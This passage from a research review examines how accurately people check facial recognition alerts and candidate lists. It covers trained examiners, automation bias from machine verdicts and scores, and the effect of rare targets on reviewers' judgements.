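Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50% without catching any fraud. The passport officers found some of the applicants, but they also picked out many strangers. They averaged eight years in the job and checked about 60 lists a day, but those with longer service did no better.

The age of the photographs explains only part of this. Ageing should make it harder to find an applicant who is on the list, but people also made many errors when the applicant was absent. White and colleagues blame the closer look-alikes that software finds in a database of millions. Bergold and Heaton (2018), in *Does filler database size influence identification accuracy?*, found an effect of database size in line-ups, and Argueta and colleagues later reported the same effect.

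The software in the passport study is more than a decade old. Newer algorithms are better at finding the right person but also better at finding strangers who resemble that person, which could make human reviewers less accurate. Edakoth and colleagues cite *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse* (Clothier and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that new algorithms can make human review more difficult, and their own results suggest the same.

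Like a stricter threshold, a better algorithm can make review harder without increasing harm in a live system, if it also raises far fewer false alerts. With a ranked list of fixed length, nothing offsets the harder review when the person sought is missing from the database, because the reviewer still gets the same number of wrong candidates.

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that reviewers made more false identifications and fewer correct ones with 100 candidates than with shorter lists, whether or not they had experience. Accurate answers tended to come quickly, and reviewers whose search had failed tended to guess. An agency that lengthens its list to make sure it includes the right person may therefore lose that benefit during review.

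Italy's police system always returns 50 candidate faces. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) imitated it with 180 untrained people in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. When the target was not on the list, participants wrongly chose someone 28% of the time if they saw the faces in a grid, and about 40% of the time if they saw them four at a time or singly. These averages include people who saw the software's similarity scores. Among those who did not, wrong choices were lowest when faces were shown singly, at 24%, compared with 31% for the grid. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment can't establish which layout is best for a reviewer who has only the photographs. Participants also had five seconds to memorise the target face before they saw the list, though they could bring it back to compare faces side by side.

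### What trained examiners add

The seven examiners in the passport study beat the other groups by about 20 percentage points. They wrongly picked strangers less often, but were no more likely than the others to say that an applicant was absent when the applicant was on the list. In an alert system, that skill would remove false alerts without missing more targets. The examiners had the same 18 seconds as everyone else, so extra time can't explain their advantage.

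The gap between professionals and students is larger when examiners can work as they would on a criminal case. Phillips and colleagues (2018) tested professional examiners in what NIST called the first measurement of their accuracy under casework conditions. Students erred on more than 30% of comparisons on average and the professional groups on fewer than 10%, according to Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). Nine of the 87 professionals got the highest possible score.

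Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, used a professional proficiency test of 20 difficult pairs. Examiners had up to two months and could use their own organisation's tools and procedures. They did about as well as modern algorithms and as super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, and all three did better than novices. Edakoth and colleagues take the study as evidence that experts and algorithms can rely on different features of a face. If so, examiners and algorithms would tend to make different mistakes, which would make an examiner more useful as a second check than their similar accuracy alone would suggest. However, few operators of a live system could spend even two minutes on an alert before the person had gone.

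*Global interlaboratory study* (Meiklejohn, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller but still useful advantage for forensic practitioners over laypeople. In the study, 18 practitioners and 16 laypeople compared 20 pairs of faces with no time limit. The measure of accuracy was the area under a curve, which is the probability that someone will rate a random true pair as more likely to match than a random false pair. Practitioners averaged 0.943 and laypeople 0.867, or d′ values of very roughly 2.2 and 1.6. At those d′ values, if both groups accepted 90% of true pairs, practitioners would also accept about 17% of false pairs and laypeople about 39%.

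About three-quarters of the laypeople in the whole study, which also covered hands and clothing, had studied or trained in some area of forensic science, so the gap between practitioners and the general public could be wider than the study found. Practitioners who felt more confident tended to be more accurate. Laypeople's confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, so an agency could not identify its best untrained reviewers by asking how sure they felt.

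Whether training produces these skills is much less clear. The passport office had no formal test for selecting examiners, but White and colleagues suggest that people who were good at the work may have chosen to stay in it. Examiners also worked alongside other specialists and may have learned from feedback. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which novices improved after being told to concentrate on particular facial features. Other recommended training methods have failed in tests.

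Experience alone is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and they did no better than students in a further test. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked or trained. *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) cites as a contrary result a 2017 study by Wirth and Carbon, in which German passport officers outperformed novices. In that study, however, longer-serving officers did worse than newer ones, perhaps because the benefit of their initial training had faded.

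The Australian result is also relevant to street stops after a camera alert, since experienced people make mistakes even when they compare a photograph with a face in front of them. Operators and street officers are probably closer to the ordinary passport staff than to the specialist examiners in how much time they have and how varied their other duties are. Evidence from examiners therefore suggests what good review could achieve, but it is a poor basis for assuming that police already achieve it.

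### Would access to the rest of the database help?

No experiment seems to have varied reviewers' access to the reference database. A direct test would send the same alerts to several groups of reviewers, showing some only the matched pair and letting others look up the listed person's other photographs or the next-closest matches. Without such a test, nobody can say how many wrongful stops a force would prevent by giving reviewers access to its database. There is some evidence, however, on the kinds of information that access would provide.

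Giving reviewers extra photographs of the listed person looks promising. In *Face search in CCTV surveillance*, Mileva and Burton (2019) asked 50 students to find people in two-minute clips from a busy railway station. The students had either one or three identity photographs of the target and could pause and rewind as often as they liked. With one photograph, they correctly said the target was absent in only 57% of the clips that did not include the target. Three photographs improved accuracy both when the target was there and when the target was not, so the students had not simply become more or less willing to identify someone.

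In a second experiment, with 24 people, accuracy was about 10% higher with 16 photographs than with one, which was close to the gain from three. This suggests that a reviewer needs only a few pictures, although a comparison across two small experiments can't rule out a modest benefit from more. *Visual search performance in ‘CCTV’ and mobile phone-like video footage* also reports better accuracy when people had studied four images instead of one.

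One reason is that a single photograph can be a poor guide to someone's appearance. Mileva and Burton describe an earlier experiment by Bindemann and Sandford in which people looked for a person among 30 photographs. Between 46% and 67% succeeded when they had one identity card, depending on the card, and 85% succeeded when they had three side by side. A police force that holds several custody photographs of a wanted person could easily show them all with an alert. The benefit might be smaller than in these experiments, since the software has already found a face that closely resembles one of the photographs.

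Mileva and Burton found no improvement from two other kinds of extra information, a video of the target moving their head and biographical details on a wanted or missing person poster. The result for biographical details gives little reason to expect that the background information British Transport Police supply with an alert will improve face comparisons, though that information may help an officer decide how to approach the person.

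The evidence on near-matches is less encouraging. Naser and colleagues summarise two older studies that tested people both on single pairs and on arrays of ten faces. In one, people wrongly accepted a stranger at a rate of 22% for pairs and 23% for arrays. In the other, the rate was 15% for pairs and 37% for arrays, and people also found fewer of the true matches in the arrays. Additional faces let the reviewer compare candidates, but they also give the reviewer more people to pick by mistake.

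Jones, Dwyer and Lewis (2015), in *Learning Faces*, tested whether seeing similar faces helps people learn a target face. Participants saw the target alternating with similar faces labelled as other people, then had to find the target among new faces. They did no better than people who had seen the target repeatedly on its own. Neither kind of experiment tests whether near-matches could warn a reviewer that a face is a common type, a use that would not require the reviewer to choose among them.

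## Experiments on reviewers who are shown the machine's verdict

In most of the experiments described so far, people compared faces without knowing the software's verdict. Real reviewers always know it, because an alert appears only when the software has found a match. Their screens may also show a score, a rank or some background on the listed person. In experiments, such information usually moves people's judgements partway towards the machine's. Whether this shift does harm depends mostly on how often the machine is right.

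### How a verdict can change a judgement

The simplest effect is a shift in criterion. A reviewer who knows that the software found a match may require less resemblance before saying yes, while sensitivity (d′) stays the same.

A verdict can also make the reviewer search less. Someone who expects a match may find the eyes and nose similar and never look at the ears, so they have less evidence and d′ falls. Another reviewer may look just as carefully but interpret ambiguous evidence to fit the verdict, for example by mistaking a shadow in a blurred image for the scar in a custody photograph. In yes-or-no answers, this change in interpretation can look like a shift in criterion, so some researchers also ask people how similar the faces seem.

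A shift in criterion can be correct, since the best criterion depends on how often alerts are true. It becomes automation bias when the reviewer gives the verdict more weight than its accuracy justifies. A reviewer can also give the verdict too much weight by counting it twice. A reviewer who starts from the fact that 47% of alerts are true has already taken the match into account, and should not become more confident on seeing "match" on the screen.

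Reviewers can err by following a wrong verdict or overruling a right one. In a live watchlist search every verdict is a match, so these errors amount to accepting a false alert or dismissing a true one. Automation bias can also lead people to miss something because the machine gave no alert, which leaves nothing to review. For example, a police officer might stop watching the crowd because a camera is scanning it. The experiments below provide little evidence on this kind of miss.

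### Labels that carry no information

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers presented to one group as a computer's earlier decision and to another as a human's. Each pair was labeled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were right only half the time. The analysis covers the 343 people who correctly judged two extra pairs of celebrity faces.

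| Label | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels moved the reviewers' criterion but did not significantly change d′. A watchlist reviewer only sees the equivalent of "same person", so the most relevant comparison is between that label and no label. The label raised acceptance of true matches by 2 percentage points and of false matches by 6. In the earlier example with 90 true and 100 false alerts, that would mean about 2 more targets found and 6 more false interventions. This is worthwhile only if missing a target is more than about three times as bad as a false intervention. The comparison is between separate groups of volunteers and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the real effect on false matches could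 be close to zero or nearly twice the 6 points measured.

In an earlier experiment, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found that people were most accurate when a label was right and less accurate when it was wrong or said "unresolved". They suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues reject that explanation because distraction should have lowered d′. Their results for the "different people" label support them well. The evidence is weaker for the "same person" label, where d′ was somewhat lower and a test with 12 pairs could miss a moderate loss. But sensitivity across the whole rating scale was nearly identical with and without labels, so a shift in criterion better explains most of the effect.

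The volunteers leaned towards a human's supposed decision as much as towards a computer's, although 18% said they did not trust other people to identify someone and only 8% said the same of computers. When agencies use two human reviewers in sequence, as the Home Office does at ports, the first reviewer's decision may therefore sway the second. Barragan and colleagues later found that labels had more influence when the faces wore masks, which is consistent with people relying on an earlier decision when they can see less.

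### When the machine is better than the reviewer

Experiments with random labels can show whether a machine's verdict influences people, but not whether a machine that is usually right would help them. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, examined the second question in five experiments with UK adults recruited online. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces unaided, then another 84. Half the pairs in each set were true matches. In the second set, most people also saw the computer's answer below the question, with instructions to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

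The verdicts came from a real algorithm that had made no errors on these faces, so the researchers created errors by reversing its verdict on some pairs, usually those closest to its threshold. Each row of the table comes from a group of 38 to 53 people.

| System's accuracy | Condition | People's accuracy alone | People's accuracy with verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
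| 97.6% | Verdict and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | People knew the system's accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | People did not know it | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs that people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs that people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | People knew the system's accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | People did not know it | 76.0% | 75.0% |

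Groups that received no verdicts did not improve, so practice cannot explain the gains. The accurate systems improved people's performance by about 7 to 10 percentage points, but in every case people did worse than the system alone.

Most of that shortfall came from overruling correct verdicts. With the 97.6% system, people who saw only its verdicts made about 14 errors in 84 pairs, while the system made 2. At most 2 of their errors could have come from following the system, so they must have overruled it wrongly at least about 12 times. They knew its exact accuracy, so they had little reason to overrule it so often.

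They also could not have beaten the system by much, even by using it perfectly. A system that is right 41 times out of 42 provides 41-to-1 evidence for its verdict, so a person should overrule it only when the faces provide even stronger evidence for the other answer. Under the signal detection model, someone with the participants' unaided d′ of about 1.65 would see such evidence in only about 8% of the system's errors, assuming those errors are no harder than other pairs. Ideal use would therefore have raised accuracy less than a tenth of a percentage point above the system's own, so the participants' main failure was scoring far below the system.

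People also followed some wrong verdicts. When the 97.6% system wrongly called two strangers the same person, accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 points from its unaided level. When it correctly matched two photographs of one person, accuracy rose by about 14 points. Subtracting the changes in the group without verdicts leaves both effects at about 12 points. For watchlist reviewers, that would mean accepting about 12 more of every hundred true alerts and about 12 more of every hundred false ones, which again resembles a shift in criterion. But the figure for false matches comes from only two pairs of faces.

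Whether human review would make a watchlist system worse, as it did in these experiments, depends on what share of the system's alerts are true. In the Western Australian police trial, about 97% were true, so reviewers who behaved like these participants would dismiss more true alerts than false ones. In the worked example, 47% are true, and the closest comparison is the system that was right 54.8% of the time. People who saw its verdicts were about 74% accurate, so they corrected many more errors than they introduced. That result is probably too favourable to human review. The researchers created the errors by reversing the verdict on nearly half the pairs, including many that were easy to judge, whereas real false alerts involve strangers who look alike.

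### Whether it helps to know the accuracy or the score

Carragher and Hancock found no significant difference between people who knew a system's exact accuracy and people who knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They had expected the second group to rely too little on the good system and too much on the poor one. They suggest that people can partly gauge a system's reliability from the kind of errors they notice.

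This result is mildly reassuring on the question of whether reviewers need to know how often alerts are true. But a reviewer whose false alerts all involve look-alikes has fewer obvious errors to learn from. The experiment also varied reviewers' knowledge of the system's overall accuracy, which is different from the precision of its alerts. Still, the result suggests that just showing reviewers a percentage may not produce the large gains that theory predicts for someone who uses it perfectly.

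Similarity scores made no significant difference either. People who saw scores gained slightly more than those who saw only verdicts, but the difference could easily be chance. Scores could have helped a lot, because the system's two errors in each set had scores just 0.05 from the threshold, closer than any correct verdict. A reviewer could have trusted the system on clear cases and looked harder at the close ones.

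In the last experiment, the researchers reversed the verdicts on face pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. People judged these pairs less accurately when they saw the wrong verdict than when they had no help, and they did not outperform the system as the researchers had expected. This weakens the common argument that a human will at least catch a machine's obvious mistakes, although people do catch many of them.

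Trust in the system has mixed effects. In a similar test, 160 people in the United States judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the system's verdicts, which were right 95% of the time. The 130 who said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points with its verdicts, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. But on the two pairs where the system was wrong, those who trusted it averaged 1.06 correct answers and the others 1.33. Both groups averaged about 1.55 on such pairs without the wrong verdicts. Fifteen people answered all 40 aided pairs correctly, so some people can outperform a good system, although a perfect score on a short test is partly luck. The average aided score was 91.3%, below the system's 95%.

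An agency that persuades its staff to trust the software should therefore expect them to dismiss fewer true alerts and accept more false ones. Both changes make staff agree with the software more often, so an agency that judges them by their agreement rate will see only an improvement.

### Scores, ranks and background information in candidate lists

When a search returns a list, a score or rank can also influence which person the reviewer chooses. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, gave 149 people two mock searches online. In each search, participants compared a surveillance image of a suspect with three candidates and could choose one or none. The researchers had found the candidates by searching the internet for similar faces, and presumed that none was the suspect.

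In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the suspect, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.58 for the middle score and 3.20 for the lowest. But the scores did not affect which candidate they identified. Of the 110 people who chose someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest score, 31.8% the middle one and 33.6% the lowest.

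In the other search, the researchers randomly assigned three descriptions to the candidates. One was said to be recently paroled after similar crimes, one to have been in prison when the crime took place, and one to have served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who made an identification, 51.2% chose the supposed parolee, about twice the share who chose either of the others. The effect on perceived similarity was smaller and less certain.

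Stewart and Kukucka conclude that both the scores and the background information impeded the searches, but their results on identifications support this only for the criminal record. Their comparison of the two is also unreliable, because the search with scores used only white faces and the search with background information used only Black faces. Most participants were white, and people often find faces of another race harder to compare, so they could have relied more on the background information for that reason.

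The experiment also cannot establish that scores are harmless. Everyone saw high scores, which could have encouraged people to choose someone without steering them to a particular candidate. About 74% identified someone in that search, although every identification was presumably wrong. In the experiment by Naser and colleagues, people who saw faces one at a time made fewer wrong choices when they had no scores. Those groups were small, but the difference is a reason for caution.

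A candidate's rank has influenced trained staff doing their own kind of work. Dror and colleagues (2012, summarised by Stewart and Kukucka) searched a fingerprint database and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. Their experience did not stop them from treating the top position as evidence. The Metropolitan Police's instruction not to assume that a high rank means a match is therefore sensible, but the experiment does not show that an instruction is enough.

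Background information can also sway fingerprint examiners. In an older experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Even if considering a confession makes examiners' conclusions more accurate, because it is relevant evidence, an investigator or court will consider the confession too. If it has already influenced the examiner, it is counted twice, and the fingerprint evidence seems stronger than it is.

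British Transport Police give reviewers some context on why a listed person may be of interest. In the mock search, context drew reviewers from one candidate to another. This cannot happen with live alerts, which show only one candidate, but the context could still make reviewers more willing to confirm a match.

### Experts, soldiers and other kinds of advice

The experiments of Howard and colleagues and of Carragher and Hancock most closely resemble live alerts, because people judged one pair of faces together with a machine's verdict. But the machine sometimes said "different", which a watchlist reviewer never sees. The mock searches and the fingerprint experiment concern candidate lists. The research below concerns only advice, where a machine suggests an answer to a person's task. It can help establish whether experts are less easily misled, but its percentages don't estimate how often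 reviewers accept false alerts.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led the public to switch to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, was 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

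Military education may have helped, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but other explanations are plausible. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to chance. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill and effort.

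Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates people's resistance to good advice. The analysis includes almost exactly as many trials as it would if it counted every easy round with AI advice, even rounds where the advice matched the person's first answer. In those rounds, people who kept an answer that was already right would count as rejecting the advice.

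In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested medical specialists on work much closer to their ordinary job. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI system's estimate. The AI reduced the experts' average error. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a limit that matters for some genetic tests. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert moved to the AI's side of the limit, which corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

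The 38 new errors are about 7% of all aided estimates, within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical research. The AI may not have caused all of them, because experts who estimate the same image twice unaided can give different answers, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without advice. The experiment also illustrates that advice can improve average accuracy while doing harm at the point where someone has to decide.

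For half the images, the experts had only 10 seconds, which makes this experiment relevant to operators who must decide before a passer-by disappears. The experts made 19 new errors with the countdown and 19 without it. They did move further towards the AI's estimates when time was short, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Their new errors were also larger under time pressure, but with so few cases that difference could be chance. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

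The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and those with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), the original paper on the experiment, also reports no clear relation between the number of errors people met at the start and how well they did. This is a reason not to count on reviewers becoming more careful after they see the machine fail.

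A police force can choose whether accepting or rejecting an alert takes more effort. The Metropolitan Police require a written report for an accepted candidate, which makes accepting more work than rejecting. If people there avoid effort in the same way, the rule should reduce false identifications, but it may also lead users to reject some true ones. An interface that let an operator accept an alert with one click but required a written reason to dismiss it would have the opposite effect.

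Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, offer a more hopeful reading of the research. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker in the three studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own work, and all four studies that found no bias had also done this. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in other studies arose because participants had no reason to check the advice carefully.

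That explanation is plausible, but a count of positive and negative results is weak evidence for it. Studies of experts are often small and can miss a real effect. The tasks also differed, and most of the studies that found bias had people predict uncertain events. The count is also slightly unreliable because the list of nine includes one study twice. The fingerprint examiners and pathologists were experts doing realistic tasks, and both groups were still swayed. The evidence suggests that motivated experts will show less automation bias than online volunteers, but not that they will be immune.

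### Stakes, accountability and the chance to ask

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Carragher and Hancock paid theirs £2.50, and acknowledge that people who use such systems at work may take the task more seriously. Higher stakes could make reviewers look longer and defer less to the machine, but they cannot make someone better at comparing faces. Carragher and Hancock also note that many professionals perform no better than the public, even when they have an incentive to do well. Higher stakes could also make reviewers more willing to accept doubtful alerts, if reviewers fear missing a dangerous person more than stopping an innocent one.

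Accountability could likewise make operators either more or less willing to dismiss an alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, so an operator might feel safer dismissing an alert than sending an officer to stop someone. But if the system logs every dismissal and the person later attacks someone, the operator will have to explain why they overruled a correct alert. Anonymous volunteers face neither kind of blame, so laboratory experiments cannot show which would matter more to police.

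Participants also could not ask the person in the photograph for a name. The experiment ends when a participant accepts a false match, but an officer who accepts one on the street can still talk to the person, and an identity document may clear up the mistake within minutes. Laboratory acceptance rates are therefore a better guide to wrongful stops than to wrongful arrests. The conversation is a safeguard only if the officer is still willing to believe that the machine was wrong. An officer who is already convinced may take a denial, or the lack of a document, as further evidence of guilt.

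## Studies of rare targets and frequent false alarms

In many face-matching experiments, half the pairs were true matches. Real alerts are seldom so evenly divided. About 97% of the alerts in the Western Australian police trial were true, while in other systems nearly all are false. Reviewers who don't know what share of alerts are true have to learn it on the job, and what they learn affects how they judge later alerts.

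### How experience can make a reviewer credulous or dismissive

The prevalence effect is the tendency to overlook whatever is rare. The precision of the alerts, not the number of targets in the crowd, determines what is rare for a reviewer. If 97% of alerts are true, the reviewer gets used to seeing two pictures of the same person and may not notice when the pictures show different people. The opposite error becomes a risk if only 1% are true, because a reviewer who is used to rejecting strangers may also reject the occasional target.

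The cry-wolf effect occurs when people become less willing to respond to alarms after many false ones. They may dismiss an alarm without looking at the evidence, as when a nurse ignores a monitor that usually beeps for nothing. Too many alerts can also harm review by leaving less time for each, even if the reviewer trusts the alerts and knows their precision.

| Influence | If most alerts are true | If most alerts are false |
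|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewer accepts too many | Reviewer accepts too many |
| Prevalence effect | Reviewer overlooks the rare false alert | Reviewer overlooks the rare true alert |
| Cry-wolf effect | Little effect | Reviewer ignores or dismisses too many |
| Workload | Favours whichever outcome takes less effort | Favours whichever outcome takes less effort |

Automation bias and the prevalence effect both push reviewers to accept alerts when most alerts are right. If most are wrong, the prevalence effect instead pushes reviewers to dismiss them, which works against automation bias. The same officer could be too trusting of watchlist alerts that are usually right, then too dismissive after moving to a fraud team whose alerts are mostly false. Some of this adjustment is correct, because the amount of evidence a reviewer should require before accepting an alert depends on how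 often alerts are right. It does harm when the reviewer adjusts too far or stops looking properly.

### Rare targets in visual search

Wolfe and colleagues ran the first experiment on the prevalence effect in visual search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

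In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one. This threshold, called the criterion, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because smaller experiments tended to find larger shifts, which can be a sign that striking results were more likely to be published.

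Most of those experiments took place in laboratories. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the routine work of 14 radiologists. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session, knowing it was an experiment.

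| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

Radiologists missed 15 of the cancers in routine work, but all six readers found seven of those 15 in the laboratory. The signs of disease in those seven were therefore visible to people who expected to find them.

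A stricter criterion explains only part of the difference. The rates in the table imply that d′ was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in routine work. If d′ had stayed at 1.8 and the radiologists had simply become stricter, flagging 20% of healthy cases, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers, not 30%. The calculation is rough, because it pools different readers and the difference in wrongly flagged cases could be due to chance. But it suggests that the radiologists were also worse at telling cancers from healthy cases in routine work, perhaps because of interruptions, tiredness or boredom.

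*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for boredom as an explanation. Sixty people looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in several analyses their minds wandered more when targets were rare. In most statistical comparisons, knowing how common the targets were added little once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

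Despite their title, Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too. Their experiment can't fully establish that daydreaming causes misses, because researchers can't randomly assign people to daydream, and those who find the task hard may both daydream more and miss more targets. If inattention is a large part of the problem, however, telling reviewers the precision of their alerts will not be enough, because people who aren't concentrating can't make good use of the figure.

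Baggage screening is another common example of a search for rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for airport screeners. Determining how many of those misses were caused by rarity would require comparing that rate with the same screeners' miss rate when the same objects were common.

Searching a suitcase also differs from reviewing an alert, because software that marks a suspicious object on an X-ray shows the screener where to look. The screener still has to decide whether the object is dangerous, so the shift in criterion should carry over to alert review better than misses caused by stopping a search too early. The mammograms that Evans and colleagues used had overlays from computer-aided detection software, and radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers, but this overall rate does not separate the cancers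 that the software had marked from the rest.

### When mismatched faces are rare

Mismatches are rare at a passport desk because nearly everyone presents their own document. *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed a quarter of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and almost half of them when 10% were. When 90% of a watchlist's alerts are true, 10% of the pairs that reviewers see are also mismatches. If reviewers behaved like the people in the experiment, they would accept about twice as large a share of false alerts as a test with equal numbers of matches and mismatches would suggest.

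Papesh and Goldinger told participants when they had made a mistake. Reviewers often don't learn of their mistakes, so Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, varied the feedback. In two of their experiments, with 83 and 85 students, mismatches made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs. Some students got feedback after every answer, some only after errors, and some never. Rarity affected accuracy significantly only when students got feedback. With the most varied photographs, though, even students without feedback became readier to say "same person" when mismatches were rare. Each experiment divided its students into nine groups of about nine, so a moderate effect on accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

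Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts towards "no target" when people learned the result after every image. They describe classification experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people received no feedback. As examples of a category became rare, people began to include weaker ones, which is the reverse of what the prevalence effect predicts. A reviewer who sees few true alerts and never learns the outcomes might similarly start to accept weaker matches. In visual search, though, withholding feedback has on average only reduced the shift towards "no target". In a few recent experiments it eliminated the shift but did not reliably reverse it.

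People may learn the mismatch rate from software's advice even without feedback. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 78 people judged three blocks of 40 pairs with the help of an algorithm that was right on 37 pairs in each block. Mismatches made up 50%, 10% or 5% of a block, but participants were not told these rates. They leaned towards "same person" in the 10% and 5% blocks, and hardly at all in the 50% block. The mismatch rate had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but the 10% and 5% blocks contained only four and two mismatches, too few to measure how many false matches people would accept.

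The algorithm labeled most pairs a match when most pairs were matches, which probably helped people learn how common matches were. Reviewers of live watchlist alerts cannot learn this from the labels, because every alert is labeled a match whether 5% or 95% of them are true. They have to rely on the faces and on any reports from the field about whether earlier alerts were correct.

Mueller and colleagues tested people who did know the rate. They made 160 pairs of male faces with the ethnic mix of London, and 16 of the pairs were mismatched. They told participants that about 10% of pairs were mismatches and that the software had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Participants judged each pair first without the software's output and then with it. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

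The software made no errors on these faces, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 100%, but nobody did. The software's output improved sensitivity about equally in both groups, but people who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and made more errors on mismatched pairs. This bias appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in the answers they gave before seeing the verdict on each pair, so earlier verdicts had evidently changed how they judged new faces.

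People who saw scores changed their answers less when the score was close to the threshold. For those who saw only verdicts, confidence rose by the same amount in clear and borderline cases. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend always showing users the score. In Carragher and Hancock's study, scores did not significantly improve accuracy, but participants could answer only yes or no, which would have hidden a change in confidence.

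Bare verdicts may not have caused the lean towards "match". Mueller and colleagues also tested 111 people who heard nothing about any software. This group's criterion did not differ significantly from the verdict group's, while the score group leaned towards "match" significantly less than this group did. So the scores may have reduced a lean that people would have had anyway in a set with so many matches.

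The experiment also did not test false alerts, the case that matters most for a watchlist. The software was always right, so people who accepted a mismatched pair did so against its advice. A watchlist reviewer who accepts a false alert is agreeing with the software. The pressure to accept is presumably stronger there, since the rarity of false alerts and the software's verdict both favour "match".

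### What reviewers learn from their mistakes

Weatherford and colleagues point out that screeners learn about only some of their mistakes. A shop assistant who wrongly rejects someone's identity card may find out when the owner produces another document, but an assistant who accepts a borrowed card usually doesn't find out.

Watchlist operators get feedback only on the alerts they accept. An officer may discover that an accepted alert was false by checking the person's name, but when an operator dismisses a true alert, the wanted person walks on and nobody finds out. This can mislead operators about how often alerts are true.

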